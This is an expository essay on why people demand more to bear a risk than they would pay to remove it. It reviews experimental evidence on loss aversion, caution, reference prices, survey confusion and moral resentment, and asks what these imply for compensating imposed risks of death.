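A court, legislature or town meeting that sets the price of an imposed risk has to decide how seriously to take people's high WTA figures. The woman who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, but wants $4,000 to bear one, may really mind the new risk that much, in which case it takes $4,000 to leave her no worse off. But if she says $4,000 because sellers usually start high, or because she misunderstood the question, much of that payment is a windfall.

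A preference can deserve respect without being rational by an economist's standards, but it should be reasonably stable. Someone with such a preference should give a similar answer next month, after a better explanation of the risk, or when the same options are worded differently. Income effects and a lack of substitutes can't explain the gap for small risks, so economists and psychologists have looked for other causes. Apart from moral objections, their main explanations are loss aversion, caution, the wish for a good deal, and confusion about the question, each of which has different implications for compensation.

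### When losses weigh more than gains

Loss aversion is the usual explanation. Let G be the value a person places on being free of some small risk, and let λ be the weight she gives to a loss compared with an equal gain. If she takes money to bear the risk, she loses safety and gains money. If she pays to remove it, she gains safety and loses money. Writing u for the utility of money, the sums that leave her exactly as well off as before satisfy

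u(WTA) = λG and λu(WTP) = G.

For small sums, each dollar is worth about as much as the last, so we can replace u(WTA) with WTA and u(WTP) with WTP. WTA is then λG, WTP is G/λ, and the ratio between them is λ². If losses count double, the ratio is 4. The woman above would value her safety at $2,000, pay $1,000 for it and demand $4,000 to give it up.

If this describes her correctly, WTA is the right measure of compensation for an imposed risk. The company takes away some of her safety, and she counts that loss double but not the money she gains, so she needs $4,000. Her WTP is only $1,000 because paying is also a loss, but she pays nothing when she is compensated. This reasoning holds only if her sense of loss lasts. If she would stop minding after a few months, $2,000 would be closer to what she needs.

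Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's version of the theory handles goods that are themselves uncertain, such as lottery tickets. In their version, people care about the money they end up with and also, with weight η, about how it compares with what they expected to have. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, give the resulting ratio of WTA to WTP as

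(1 + ηλ)/(1 + η),

which is 1.5 when λ = 2 and η = 1. The equation they start from for the buyer actually gives a smaller ratio. Take a ticket with an even chance of $10 or nothing, which an owner would sell for $5 under the theory. A buyer who pays $4 will end up either $6 ahead or $4 behind. The $6 counts once as money and once more as a gain, which makes 12. The $4 counts once as money and twice more as a loss, which also makes 12. So $4 is the most she would pay, and the ratio is 1.25. On either figure, the same degree of loss aversion produces a much smaller gap for lottery tickets than the ratio of 4 for ordinary goods.

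### Mugs and tokens

The classic evidence comes from classroom experiments in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990). First, 44 Cornell University students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, at a value that differed from student to student. Standard theory predicted 33 trades over three rounds, and the students made 33. The experimenters then gave half of the students a coffee mug that sold for $6 in the campus bookstore. Because they chose the recipients at random, about half of the mugs, 11, should have changed hands. In four rounds under the same rules, the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.25 to $2.75.

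The tokens show that the students understood the rules and were not overcharging out of habit. They were reluctant to sell only when they might want to keep the object.

Another experiment, with 77 students at Simon Fraser University, included a third group called "choosers", who started without a mug and chose at each price between a mug and the money. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Sellers and choosers had the same options, to go home with a mug or with cash, so no difference in wealth can explain why sellers wanted more than twice as much. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the gap reflects a true difference in preferences.

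These figures don't quite fit the formula. Choosers lose nothing either way, so their $3.12 corresponds to G. The sellers' $7.12 then implies that losses count 2.3 times as much as gains, and buyers, who lose money, should have offered only $1.37. They offered more than twice that, as if they hardly counted the money as a loss. The formula did better at the University of British Columbia, where the experimenters left the price tags on the mugs. Sellers there wanted $7.00 and choosers $3.50, so the formula predicts that buyers would offer $1.75, close to the $2.00 they did offer.

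### Whether loss-averse people have larger gaps

If loss aversion causes the gap, the most loss-averse people should have the largest gaps. Chapman and colleagues tested this on 4,000 American adults in surveys with real payments between 2015 and 2020. Each person named selling and buying prices for two lottery tickets, such as one with an even chance of 10,000 points (about $10) or nothing. Lottery tickets involve only money. With mugs, finding no correlation between loss aversion and the gap could mean only that people feel differently about losing mugs and losing dollars.

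On average, people wanted 90 per cent of a ticket's expected value to sell it and would pay 68 per cent to buy it. But 30 per cent of them would pay more for a ticket than they would accept for it. The surveys measured loss aversion in three ways, all using gambles in which people could lose money. In one, participants said how large a loss they would risk for an even chance of a fixed gain. More loss-averse people did not have larger gaps on any of the three measures, and on one they had smaller gaps. Careless answers are unlikely to explain this, because people who answered two versions of the same question gave similar answers, and the researchers corrected for the remaining error.

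Results from other samples are mixed. An earlier study of students at Brown University found that the more loss-averse students had larger gaps. Chapman and colleagues found hints of the same link among students at the University of Pittsburgh and among participants who scored in the top 5 to 10 per cent on an intelligence test. In Germany, one study of non-students found a clear link for a physical object, while another, of a representative sample, found none. Loss aversion may well explain the gap for some people, but the evidence that it does so for the general public is weak.

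The surveys also found almost no correlation between WTA and WTP (about −0.1), so what someone would pay for a lottery ticket is almost no help in predicting what she would accept for it. If the same is true of safety, multiplying a person's WTP by 4 will not give her WTA, even if the average ratio is 4. But the correlation may be higher for safety, because differences in income, age and family circumstances probably move both prices in the same direction. A lottery ticket has the same expected cash value for everybody, so there is less reason for its two prices to vary together.

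The answers did follow a pattern, however. People's selling prices were closely related to the sure sums they judged as good as a given gamble, and their buying prices to the gambles they judged as good as a given sure sum. These two sets of answers were only weakly related to each other. People seem to take the position of a seller or a buyer depending on the question, and to answer fairly consistently within each position. When many of the same people repeated the survey six months later, their answers correlated moderately with their earlier ones (0.33 to 0.44). So WTA could be a fairly stable trait and still reflect how a person sells things more than how much she values them.

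### Whether people mind the risk or the money

An ordinary comparison of WTP and WTA changes the direction of both the risk and the payment. Respondents pay for a lower risk under WTP and receive money for a higher one under WTA. Viscusi and Huber (2012), in *Reference-Dependent Valuations of Risk*, separated these changes in a survey of 4,745 American households about stomach illness from tap water. The illness lasts about a week, and respondents learned that the average person has a 50 in 1,000 chance of catching it each year.

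Each respondent answered one of four versions of the survey. In the WTP version, she could pay a higher water bill for a lower risk. In the WTA version, she could have a lower bill in exchange for a higher risk. In the third version, ageing pipes were about to raise the risk to, say, 70 in 1,000, and she could either accept that or pay $100 a year to keep it at 50 in 1,000. In the fourth, like the mug choosers, she could have either a lower bill or a lower risk. The survey then adjusted the options to find the point at which she had no preference. The table shows the average value of a 1 in 1,000 risk of illness in each version.

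| | Bill may rise | Bill may fall |
|---|---|---|
| Risk may fall | $12.50 (WTP) | $22.80 |
| Risk may rise | $12.52 | $57.10 (WTA) |

When the bill may rise, the value is the same whether the risk may rise or fall, whereas if people mainly disliked new risks, both figures in the bottom row would be high. When the bill may fall, the value is 1.8 times as high in the top row and 4.6 times as high in the bottom one. People seem to resist paying an extra dollar more than they welcome saving one, and Viscusi and Huber conclude that money accounts for most of the gap. Going from $12.50 to $57.10 requires changing the direction of both the money and the risk, and the share due to each depends on which is changed first. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale attributes about 70 per cent of the gap to money and 30 per cent to risk.

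The direction of the risk matters when people are receiving money. In the right-hand column, a rising risk has 2.5 times the value of a falling one. People whom a developer pays for exposing them to a risk are in the same position, since they receive money while their risk rises. The $12.52 may also reflect how respondents understood the question. Those who heard that ageing pipes would raise the risk may have taken the higher risk as settled and the payment as an ordinary purchase of safety. They would then have answered as people did in the WTP version, however much they disliked the new risk.

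Income effects cannot explain these results. The largest change in any bill was $120 a year, about 0.2 per cent of the average household's income. Viscusi and Huber estimate that losing $120 of income would change the value a household places on a 1 in 1,000 risk by less than a cent. The size of the gap is less certain. In the raw answers, WTA is only about twice WTP. The ratio of 4.6 comes from a statistical model that allows for people whose prices lay outside the range the survey offered. As in New Zealand, the result therefore depends heavily on how analysts treat the highest demands.

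The results could favour either measure, depending on why the direction of the money matters. If paying is painful, WTP understates what safety is worth, and WTA avoids this problem because people who receive compensation don't have to pay. If people give too little weight to money coming in, WTA is too high, because a cheque is worth its full amount once they spend it. The survey could only compare the weights people put on rising and falling bills, so we cannot tell from it which explanation is right.

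The $22.80 figure partly avoids both problems because it comes from a choice between two gains. A court could offer a similar choice to people a company has already exposed to a risk, by asking what payment they would value as much as having the risk removed. But people who never agreed to the risk may reject using it as the starting point.

### Gaps that shrink as the stakes grow

A fixed degree of loss aversion also implies that the ratio of WTA to WTP is the same at every scale. With λ = 2, WTA is four times WTP whether the change in risk is worth $20 or $20,000. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) shows that a fixed λ cannot explain a gap that shrinks as transactions get larger. Loss aversion can explain such a gap only if λ itself moves towards 1.

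The paper describes a set of preferences in which λ depends on the range of possible gains and losses. In one example, λ is 1.05 for a single unit of a good and 1.00002 for 100 units. With the simple formula above, the ratio of WTA to WTP would fall from 1.10 to almost exactly 1. Charles-Cadogan chose these numbers to illustrate the idea and presents no new data, so whether λ really falls in this way is unknown. The American job changers had a lot at stake and showed no significant gap, which would fit this pattern, but self-selection could explain their behaviour equally well.

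If loss aversion fades as the stakes grow, the choice between WTA and WTP matters less for large transactions. But Charles-Cadogan expects fading when a transaction becomes "familiar, large, or market-like", and a danger to a whole population is large but is neither familiar nor traded in a market. For large risks of death, standard economic theory also predicts a gap that doesn't depend on loss aversion.

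### Not knowing what a risk is worth

Most people have never had to decide what a 1 in 10,000 risk is worth to them. In *Caution and Reference Effects*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) show that uncertainty about what something is worth is enough to produce a gap if people are cautious. Suppose a woman is unsure whether avoiding some risk is worth $200 or $500 to her. She offers only $200 to buy safety because she worries about overpaying, but demands $500 to give it up because she worries about selling it for too little.

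In the model, a person has several ways of valuing things in mind and judges each option by the one that makes it look worst. If she pays z dollars to remove the risk, she values the deal at the smaller of 200 − z and 500 − z, which is 200 − z, so she will pay at most $200. If she receives r dollars to bear the risk, she values the deal at the smaller of r − 200 and r − 500, which is r − 500, so she will accept no less than $500. This gap arises even though she gives losses no more weight than gains.

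Caution fits several findings that loss aversion does not. Cautious people can have a large gap without disliking gambles that might lose them money, a combination found in the American surveys. Their WTA and WTP can also be unrelated, since the bottom of someone's range may not be a good guide to the top. Familiar goods should have smaller gaps because people have a better idea of what they are worth, and good information should narrow the gap. Both patterns are well established.

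It also explains the values that mug choosers gave. Someone choosing between cash and a mug of uncertain worth will cautiously assume that the mug is worth little, just as a buyer does. Choosers and buyers should therefore give similar values, as they did at Simon Fraser, where choosers valued the mug at $3.12 and buyers at $2.87.

The water survey is harder to explain by caution. When respondents had to accept either a higher bill or a higher risk, their answers were as low as in the WTP version, although a cautious person would assume that the risk was as bad as it might be and give an answer as high as in the WTA version. When they could have either a lower bill or a lower risk, their answers were nearly twice WTP, although a cautious person would assume that the reduction in risk was worth little and give an answer equal to WTP.

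The theory also does not obviously explain the 30 per cent of Americans who would pay more for a ticket than they would accept for it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that "incautious" people, who judge each option by its most favourable valuation, would behave like this. Allowing for both cautious and incautious people makes the theory fit better but harder to refute.

If caution causes the gap, WTP is a lower bound on the value of the risk and WTA is an upper bound. Paying the woman $500 guarantees that she is no worse off by any value she considers plausible, while paying $200 guarantees only that the company doesn't overpay. A payment of $350 would be wrong by at most $150 either way. A company that imposes the risk without asking has a weak claim to the benefit of the doubt, which favours WTA. But the company can legitimately reduce the bill by helping people work out what the risk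 means to them, which should narrow the range if done honestly.

### Wanting a good deal

Buyers and sellers may care about the terms of a trade as well as the thing they are trading. In a theory by Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick, a person knows what an object is worth to her but also has a reference price in mind, usually the market price. She won't pay more than the lower of the two or accept less than the higher. If a mug is worth $3 to her and sells for $6 in the shop, she will pay up to $3 for it but won't sell it for less than $6, because that would feel like a bad deal.

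Weaver and Frederick tested this by changing the price tag on candy. With a tag of $1.49, sellers wanted $1.58 on average and buyers offered $1.20. With a tag of $4.00 on the same candy, sellers wanted $2.88, about 80 per cent more, but buyers offered only $1.54.

In *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020) checked whether ownership also changes what people believe about an object. They gave some University of Warwick students a water bottle with the university's logo and offered others the chance to buy one. In the first experiment, the median seller wanted £4 and the median buyer offered £1, though both groups had similar beliefs about the prices of water bottles in general.

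In the second experiment, participants also judged the bottle's quality. Sellers thought it was better than 35 per cent of bottles on the market and wanted a price higher than 21 per cent of market prices. Buyers thought it was better than 30 per cent of bottles but offered a price higher than only 5.5 per cent of market prices. Both groups estimated its market price at about £5. Owners therefore did not value the bottle's quality much more highly than buyers did. Buyers wanted a bargain, while sellers asked for a price closer to what they thought the bottle should cost.

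In this account, if the reference price is higher than the object's value to a person, WTP shows that value and WTA shows what she thinks the object should sell for. That would favour WTP as a measure of harm. If the reference price is lower, WTA shows her own value. In experiments with consumer goods, the market price is usually higher than the personal value.

Much of this may not apply to risks of death. These risks are not sold in shops, and the largest gaps occur for goods without a market price, where people have the least to compare an offer with. People might still have a figure in mind, such as a well-known court award or a wage premium for dangerous work. If so, the theory predicts that publicity about a large settlement would raise what people demand but hardly change what they would pay.

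### Misunderstanding the question

Perhaps the gap comes from the experiments. Many use a method in which people name a price and a random draw then sets the actual price. A seller sells if the draw is at or above the price she named, and she receives the amount drawn. Exaggerating cannot get her a better price and may make her miss a sale she would have wanted, so she does best by stating her true value. But that isn't obvious, and someone who treats the question as ordinary haggling will ask for too much when selling and offer too little when buying.

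In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported that the gap for mugs disappeared once people had extensive training and practice with the method. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate this result, but the gap for mugs persisted even though their participants had the training and practised for real money. It persisted even among people who never made a plainly inferior choice during the practice rounds, and who therefore seemed to understand the method. Kahneman and colleagues had also used a random price in one experiment and explicitly told students that their answers could not affect it. The median price was still $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers.

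The evidence on public goods is more favourable to Plott and Zeiler. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept*, a study of wetlands in northern Quebec, looked at whether respondents thought the survey would have consequences. Someone who thinks her answer will change nothing has no reason to answer very carefully. Among respondents who held at least a "moderate" belief that the survey mattered, the ratio of WTA to WTP was close to 1.

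This result matters because it concerns a good that people can't buy for themselves, and earlier studies have found some of their largest gaps for such goods. It suggests that a well-designed survey could ask about WTA without getting inflated answers. However, people who expect officials to act on a survey may differ from those who don't in other ways, such as their trust in government. The result also may not apply to imposed risk, since losing a wetland is very different from facing a greater chance of death.

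If confusion explained the whole gap, the choice between willingness to accept and willingness to pay would hardly matter for small risks, since a careful survey would get about the same figure for both. Without such a survey, the true value would probably lie between the two figures, because haggling raises the amount people say they would accept and lowers the amount they say they would pay. The replication makes it unlikely that confusion explains the whole gap for mugs, but it could still explain a good part of the gap for safety.

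### Whether giving to charity changes the gap

A recent experiment suggests that the gap can change within minutes. Ho and Nagler (2025), in *Does Altruism Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, recruited about 1,700 Americans online and asked for their buying or selling prices for a lottery ticket with an even chance of $100. Two-thirds of them first decided how much of a separate $100 to give to charity. To vary how much people gave, the researchers told some that participants in an earlier study had given 69 per cent of their money and told others 11 per cent. They also asked some people how much they wanted to give and others how much they wanted to keep.

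People who gave more because of these prompts had a smaller gap afterwards. Being asked the charity question first had no significant effect overall, so the result depends on comparisons within the group that was asked it first. Ho and Nagler think giving gets people used to parting with what they own, though they accept that it might instead reduce loss aversion or caution.

The ticket was worth the same before and after a donation to the Red Cross. If donating can still change the price people put on it, a single answer to a WTA question is a weak basis for compensation. But many genuine preferences also shift with recent experience, and the result does not show whether the larger or the smaller gap is closer to what people would want on reflection. The result is a reason to ask people more than once and in more than one setting, whichever measure sets the payment.

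### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Most studies test one explanation at a time, often with mugs or lottery tickets. A better test would compare several explanations using a real but minor risk, such as a small chance of a stomach upset. Suppose the typical participant would pay $200 to remove the risk and wants $500 to bear it. Any of the four explanations could account for these amounts, but they make different predictions about what would change them.

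The researchers could randomly assign people to one of three treatments before asking for their prices. The first group would discuss the illness at length with a doctor and with people who have had it, until they had little doubt about how much they would mind it. The second would learn that participants elsewhere had received $800. The third would practise the pricing method for real money until they stopped making mistakes. The table shows what the typical participant would pay and demand after each treatment if a single explanation accounted for the whole gap.

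| Cause of the gap | After removing doubt | After news of $800 | After paid practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | $200 and $500 | $200 and $500 | $200 and $500 |
| Caution | One figure from $200 to $500 | Depends on what she infers | $200 and $500 |
| Wanting a good deal | $200 and $500 | $200 and $800 | $200 and $500 |
| Confusion | $200 and $500 | $200 and $500 | One figure, probably in between |

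A cautious person might take the $800 as a sign that the illness is worse than she thought, so the second treatment is a poor test of caution. The other two columns distinguish caution from confusion without this problem.

Loss aversion predicts no change in any column, but seeing no change would be weak evidence for it because a treatment may have failed, so it needs a separate test. The researchers could offer each participant an even chance that her risk of illness will rise or fall by the same small amount. Her overall chance of falling ill stays the same, so under standard theory she should not care whether she takes the gamble, but a loss-averse person will take it only if paid. If loss aversion explains the gap for safety, the people who want the most money to take this gamble should also have the highest ratios of WTA to WTP.

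## Whether outrage at being put at risk belongs in the price

Loss aversion, caution, the wish for a good deal and confusion can all affect the price people put on a coffee mug as well as on a danger. When people price their own safety, they may also have moral objections. The woman who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death may have several reasons for wanting $4,000 to bear one. Part of the $4,000 covers the harm she expects, both the chance of dying and the worry that goes with it. Part may reflect resentment that a company would endanger her for its own gain. Part may also reflect a dislike of complicity, if she does not want to be someone who sells her safety or her children's.

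In a WTA survey, respondents say how much money they would accept to let a company put them at risk. People who give permission become complicit, but they have less to resent than people whom the company exposes without asking. The survey answers may therefore include compensation for complicity, which the victims of an imposed risk don't share, and leave out the victims' resentment at not being asked.

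### Chosen and unchosen risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more people mind a risk they have not chosen. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with benefits for voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, and involuntary ones, such as living with electric power. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones for the same benefit. Taken literally, this means that if the VSL for a chosen risk is $10 million, the VSL for an imposed one would be $10 billion.

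Few people would defend Starr's number today. He worked from accident statistics and assumed that society accepts the risks it lives with, but people may put up with a danger because they do not know about it or cannot stop it. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and others later asked people directly what levels of risk they would accept. People wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks, but also for risks that were unfamiliar or hard to control. People also dread many involuntary risks, such as nuclear power, so Starr's comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the lack of choice.

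A cleaner method is to hold the harm constant and change only its cause. *Stated willingness to pay for public goods* (1993) describes a study in which people said what they would pay to prevent or remedy threats to health or the environment. Some respondents learned that the cause was human and others that it was natural. Respondents offered significantly more when the cause was human, but the effect was not large.

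Willingness to pay (WTP) is a poor test of resentment, because someone who is angry with a polluter may not see why she should pay for the clean-up. In 1999, Michael Walker and colleagues compared WTP with willingness to accept (WTA) for environmental damage and found a larger gap between them when people had caused the damage than when nature had. This fits the idea that resentment raises WTA more than WTP. But respondents in such studies are mostly angry on behalf of a forest or the public, and they may feel differently about a danger to themselves.

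### A tree that dies if its owner sells it

The evidence on complicity is more direct. Hoffman and Spitzer describe an experiment by Rebecca Boyce and colleagues (1992) with small houseplants that look like pine trees. Some participants received a tree and named a price for selling it back, while others received only cash and named a price for buying one. A random draw then decided which trades took place. Participants completed ten practice rounds before the real one.

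In half the sessions, the experimenters announced that they would kill any tree that participants did not buy or keep. One randomly chosen participant had to watch and confirm to the others that the trees were dead. In the other sessions, the experimenters did not say what would happen to the trees.

| Fate of trees left with the experimenters | Mean WTP | Mean WTA | WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | $4.81 | $8.00 | 1.7 |
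| Killed | $7.81 | $18.43 | 2.4 |

The threat raised willingness to pay by $3.00 and willingness to accept by $10.43. Most people would feel more responsible for selling their own tree when it will then die than for failing to save a tree by offering too little.

Loss aversion could account for some of this difference. If the threat had only made the trees more valuable to everyone, and owners had weighted the loss as before, WTA would have risen in the same proportion as WTP, to about $13. The remaining $5.40 is roughly what owners wanted for feeling responsible for a tree's death, though some of it may reflect annoyance with the experimenters for killing trees.

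Biel, Johansson-Stenman and Nilsson (2011), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap revisited*, tested whether morality causes the gap. Given evidence that the gap disappears for ordinary goods in well-designed experiments, they predicted that it would remain for goods with a moral character, such as a contribution to a good cause. Participants accepted or rejected fixed offers of real money and reported their emotions and moral views. The results were consistent with the prediction and with the idea that emotions and moral perceptions explain much of the gap. An earlier version, *Emotions, Morality and Public Goods*, gives regret as an example of such an emotion.

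Two other results make it unlikely that morality explains the whole gap. In their replication, Fehr and colleagues still found a gap for mugs after careful training, though mugs have little moral significance. Conversely, *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept* found almost no gap for wetlands among people who believed the survey mattered, although many people would consider protecting wetlands a good cause.

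Burton, Chilton and Jones (2000), in *The WTP/WTA Discrepancy*, deliberately chose a good that would raise few ethical questions, a lottery ticket with an even chance of £40 or nothing. They asked 61 people for a buying price, a selling price and their reasons for each. Most wanted more to sell the ticket than they would pay for it. Two coders found signs of regret, such as imagining selling a ticket that then wins, 23 times in the reasons for selling prices and once in the reasons for buying prices. So regret can affect a selling price even when the good raises few ethical questions.

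Survey figures for willingness to accept (WTA) include a part due to regret and complicity in selling. Victims of an imposed risk have sold nothing, so a court that uses these figures to compensate them could subtract that part without deciding whether moral feelings deserve compensation. However, an experiment with houseplants cannot show how large that part is.

### Trades that people will not consider

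Psychologists call a trade taboo if it exchanges something people regard as sacred, such as a human life, for something ordinary, such as money. In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) gave 248 people, many of them students, short descriptions of proposals that would save them money. Each person saw 11 of the 22 proposals, of which 18 were potentially taboo and four were harmless versions of some of these. For example, one proposal had an insurer charge black customers more than white ones, and the harmless version had an insurer charge smokers more than non-smokers.

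People who did not favour a proposal had to name the smallest saving that would make them approve of it. The researchers counted an answer as a protest if it was zero or absurdly high, or if the person left it blank and rejected the idea of putting a dollar value on the proposal. By this measure, 46 per cent of responses to the taboo proposals were protests, compared with 12 per cent for the harmless ones.

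Much of that difference arises because most people liked the harmless proposals and so never had to name a price. Among responses from people who disapproved or were undecided, and so did have to name one, 60 per cent were protests when the proposal was taboo and 35 per cent when it was harmless. Some of the people who protested over harmless proposals may have been refusing to answer an odd question.

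The researchers also combined each person's answers into a disapproval score from 0 to 24. The average scores for four of the proposals give some indication of how much it matters who is responsible for a danger.

| Decision | Average disapproval |
|---|---|
| A car company does not recall a model because repairs would cost a lot relative to the lives saved | 18.5 |
| A utility cuts its customers' bills by polluting more, and more children die of asthma | 18.2 |
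| A state does not improve a dangerous highway because of the cost | 14.5 |
| A state does not improve a highway that has had no serious accidents | 4.3 |

People disapproved of the car company more than of the state, though both let people die to save money. The comparison is only suggestive, because a defective car and a bad road differ in other ways. The scores also measure how people judge a harm to the public in general. Respondents stood to gain from the proposals, and they often refused because they did not want to be complicit by profiting from somebody else's death, rather than because they resented being victims.

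Anger and disgust were the reasons that best distinguished the worst proposals from the others. Respondents also found the worst proposals easy to judge and the ones in the middle hardest. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that when a proposal seems bad enough, people see no need to consider the details. If so, an analyst may learn little about the size of the risk from even a sincere refusal, because the person refusing may never have thought about it.

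### What a dollar answer measures

If resentment does belong in the price, someone has to work out how many dollars it is worth, and the people who feel it may be unable to say. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that when people answer questions about public issues in dollars, they are mostly expressing how much they like or dislike something, and that dollars are a bad scale for rating such attitudes.

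Some of the evidence comes from an experiment on punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. The researchers wrote 28 cases in which a company's product had injured someone, and showed ten of them to each of 899 adults eligible for jury service. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, another rated how severely it deserved punishment, and a third set an award in dollars. The three groups ranked the cases in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between awards and outrage ratings and 0.92 between awards and punishment ratings.

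People who are equally furious can name very different dollar amounts, because a dollar scale, unlike a rating scale, has no upper limit, and they have no standard for converting fury into dollars. Two people may both circle 7 out of 7, then write down $100,000 and $10 million. They can agree on which company behaved worst and still differ by a factor of 100 on every award. An average of such answers depends heavily on the largest ones.

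Attitudes are also insensitive to quantity. In one survey that Kahneman and colleagues discuss, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds a year from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They were probably reacting to the image of a single bird soaked in oil, which doesn't change with the number of birds. In another survey, people said they would pay only 29 per cent more to prevent three times as many road injuries.

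This argument probably goes too far if it implies that dollar answers contain no information about amounts. In New Zealand, people offered about twice as much for a reduction in road risk that was two and a half times as large, roughly what one would expect if they were expressing a preference. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people who demanded millions disapproved more strongly than people who demanded thousands. But the correlation was only 0.30, so disapproval accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the logarithm of these large answers. Kahneman and colleagues allow that one can accept their account of hypothetical answers and still think that standard theory describes decisions with real consequences.

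### A moral charge that does not grow with the risk

In another experiment on punitive damages, people found a company's behaviour just as outrageous when the harm was mild as when it was severe. If resentment at an imposed risk works the same way, it adds the same amount to the price whatever the size of the risk.

Suppose that the $4,000 the woman demands for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death consists of $1,000 for the expected harm, which is proportional to the risk, and $3,000 for resentment, which is the same for any risk. She would then want $13,000 for a risk of 1 in 1,000 and $3,100 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. Per expected death, her price would be $13 million for the 1 in 1,000 risk, $40 million for the 1 in 10,000 risk, and $310 million for the 1 in 100,000 risk. A company that exposed her to ten separate risks of 1 in 100,000 would owe her $31,000, but it would owe only $4,000 if it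 combined them into a single risk of about 1 in 10,000. An analyst who scaled her $4,000 answer in proportion to the risk would predict $400 for a risk of 1 in 100,000, when she would actually demand $3,100.

Some recent surveys estimate a moral charge of this kind separately. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, asked 651 people to choose between organ transplant policies that differed in cost, lives saved and quality of life. In simplified form, their model values each policy as

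value of its health benefits − taboo penalty − cost.

The penalty applies whenever a policy saves money compared with an alternative but does worse on something sacred, such as the number of lives saved. It is the same size for one extra death as for a hundred. Its money value is what people would pay to avoid this taboo trade, on top of what they would pay to save the lives.

Some respondents first read a warning that people tend to overstate what they would pay in surveys, along with a request to choose as if the decision were real. The warning reduced what people said they would pay to save lives, but on average it did not change what they said they would pay to avoid a taboo trade. Religious respondents said they would pay more than others to avoid such trades only when they had not read the warning. The dislike of taboo trades is therefore not just exaggeration in survey answers, although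 some religious respondents may have overstated theirs.

People may also overstate moral concerns because it makes them feel good about themselves. *Self-image and valuation of moral goods* reports that people were willing to give more to a World Wildlife Fund project when the money was hypothetical than when it was real, but showed no such difference for a restaurant voucher. For the same reason, people may too often refuse to sell safety in hypothetical choices, since turning down imaginary money, like donating it, costs them nothing.

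### Why a company might owe money for resentment

Compensation set at willingness to accept (WTA) is meant to leave people no worse off than they were. Being wronged can make someone's life worse even if the danger never materialises, because she may lie awake over it or lose trust in the people around her. If $3,000 of her WTA reflects resentment, a court that leaves it out pays her too little. Economists do not usually ask people to justify their preferences. They value a widow's wedding ring at the price she would accept for it, including whatever she would want for its associations.

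Moral answers are not necessarily mistakes. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann argue in *The Indifference Curve, Motivation, and Morality in Contingent Valuation* that some apparently irrational answers in environmental surveys arise because people answer partly on ethical grounds. A person who demands as much compensation to accept a small risk as a moderate one may be objecting to the act of imposing risk.

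Requiring companies to pay for resentment would also give them a reason to cause less of it. Suppose that consulting the public properly and sharing some profits would cost a developer $500 a person, and would reduce the compensation needed for each person's resentment from $3,000 to $1,000. If the developer has to pay that compensation, these measures save it $1,500 a person overall. If it owes only for the expected harm, it spends the $500 and saves nothing.

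### Why the price may be the wrong place for it

All this assumes that the $3,000 measures a loss. It might instead reflect a judgement that the company behaved badly, which a person can hold firmly without being any worse off. In the punitive damages study, people awarded much more against large companies than against small ones, though they did not find the behaviour more outrageous or want a more severe punishment. They were setting a punishment, and it takes more money to hurt a large company. A victim's loss does not depend on the defendant's wealth, but someone angry at a profitable developer might still consider that wealth when she names a price for her own exposure, which would make her WTA partly a fine.

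If she wants the company to answer for what it did, money may be a poor substitute. An apology, a prosecution or a ban might satisfy her more than $3,000. Offering to pay her could even add to the insult, as it may have done for some of the Swiss residents who turned against a nuclear waste site after being offered compensation.

Paying each person for her own resentment would also be unfair. If two neighbours bear the same risk but only one is furious about it, she would receive more. People who expect to be treated badly, perhaps because they always have been, may feel the least resentment and would then be paid the least. Outrage can also rest on false reports. A company that has exposed people to almost no risk should not owe them thousands of dollars because a newspaper got the facts wrong. To exclude such cases, a court would have to decide whether the company had wronged anyone, and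 if it had, the court could penalise the wrong directly.

Charging for resentment as well as imposing a penalty may count the same wrong twice. Suppose a project is worth $6,000 to the developer for each person it exposes to risk, and causes each of them $1,000 of expected harm and $3,000 of resentment. The project is worth doing even if the resentment counts in full. But if a jury expresses the same outrage by adding $3,000 per person in punitive damages, the developer will face a bill of $7,000 per person and abandon the project. The victims are paid twice only if the penalty goes to them rather than to the state, and in that case the court could deduct one payment from the other.

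An experiment could show how far a penalty can replace compensation. Researchers could ask people to imagine that their water has exposed them to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and to say how much money would make up for the exposure. They would tell some people that the cause was natural arsenic, others that it was a public authority that saved money for its schools, and others that it was a company that saved money for its owners. A relief fund would pay in every case, so that nobody could use the payment to punish whoever was responsible. Any extra amount people wanted when the cause was the company rather than arsenic would measure resentment at being wronged, and the difference between the company and the authority would show how much of that resentment was about profit.

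The researchers could double the risk for some respondents to see whether the resentment grows with it. They could tell others that the company had apologised, or that a court had already fined it heavily. If people who were told about the fine wanted less from the fund, punishment would be partly compensating them, and charging the company in full for both would count the same wrong twice. If they wanted just as much, that would be evidence that resentment is a loss which punishment does not repair.

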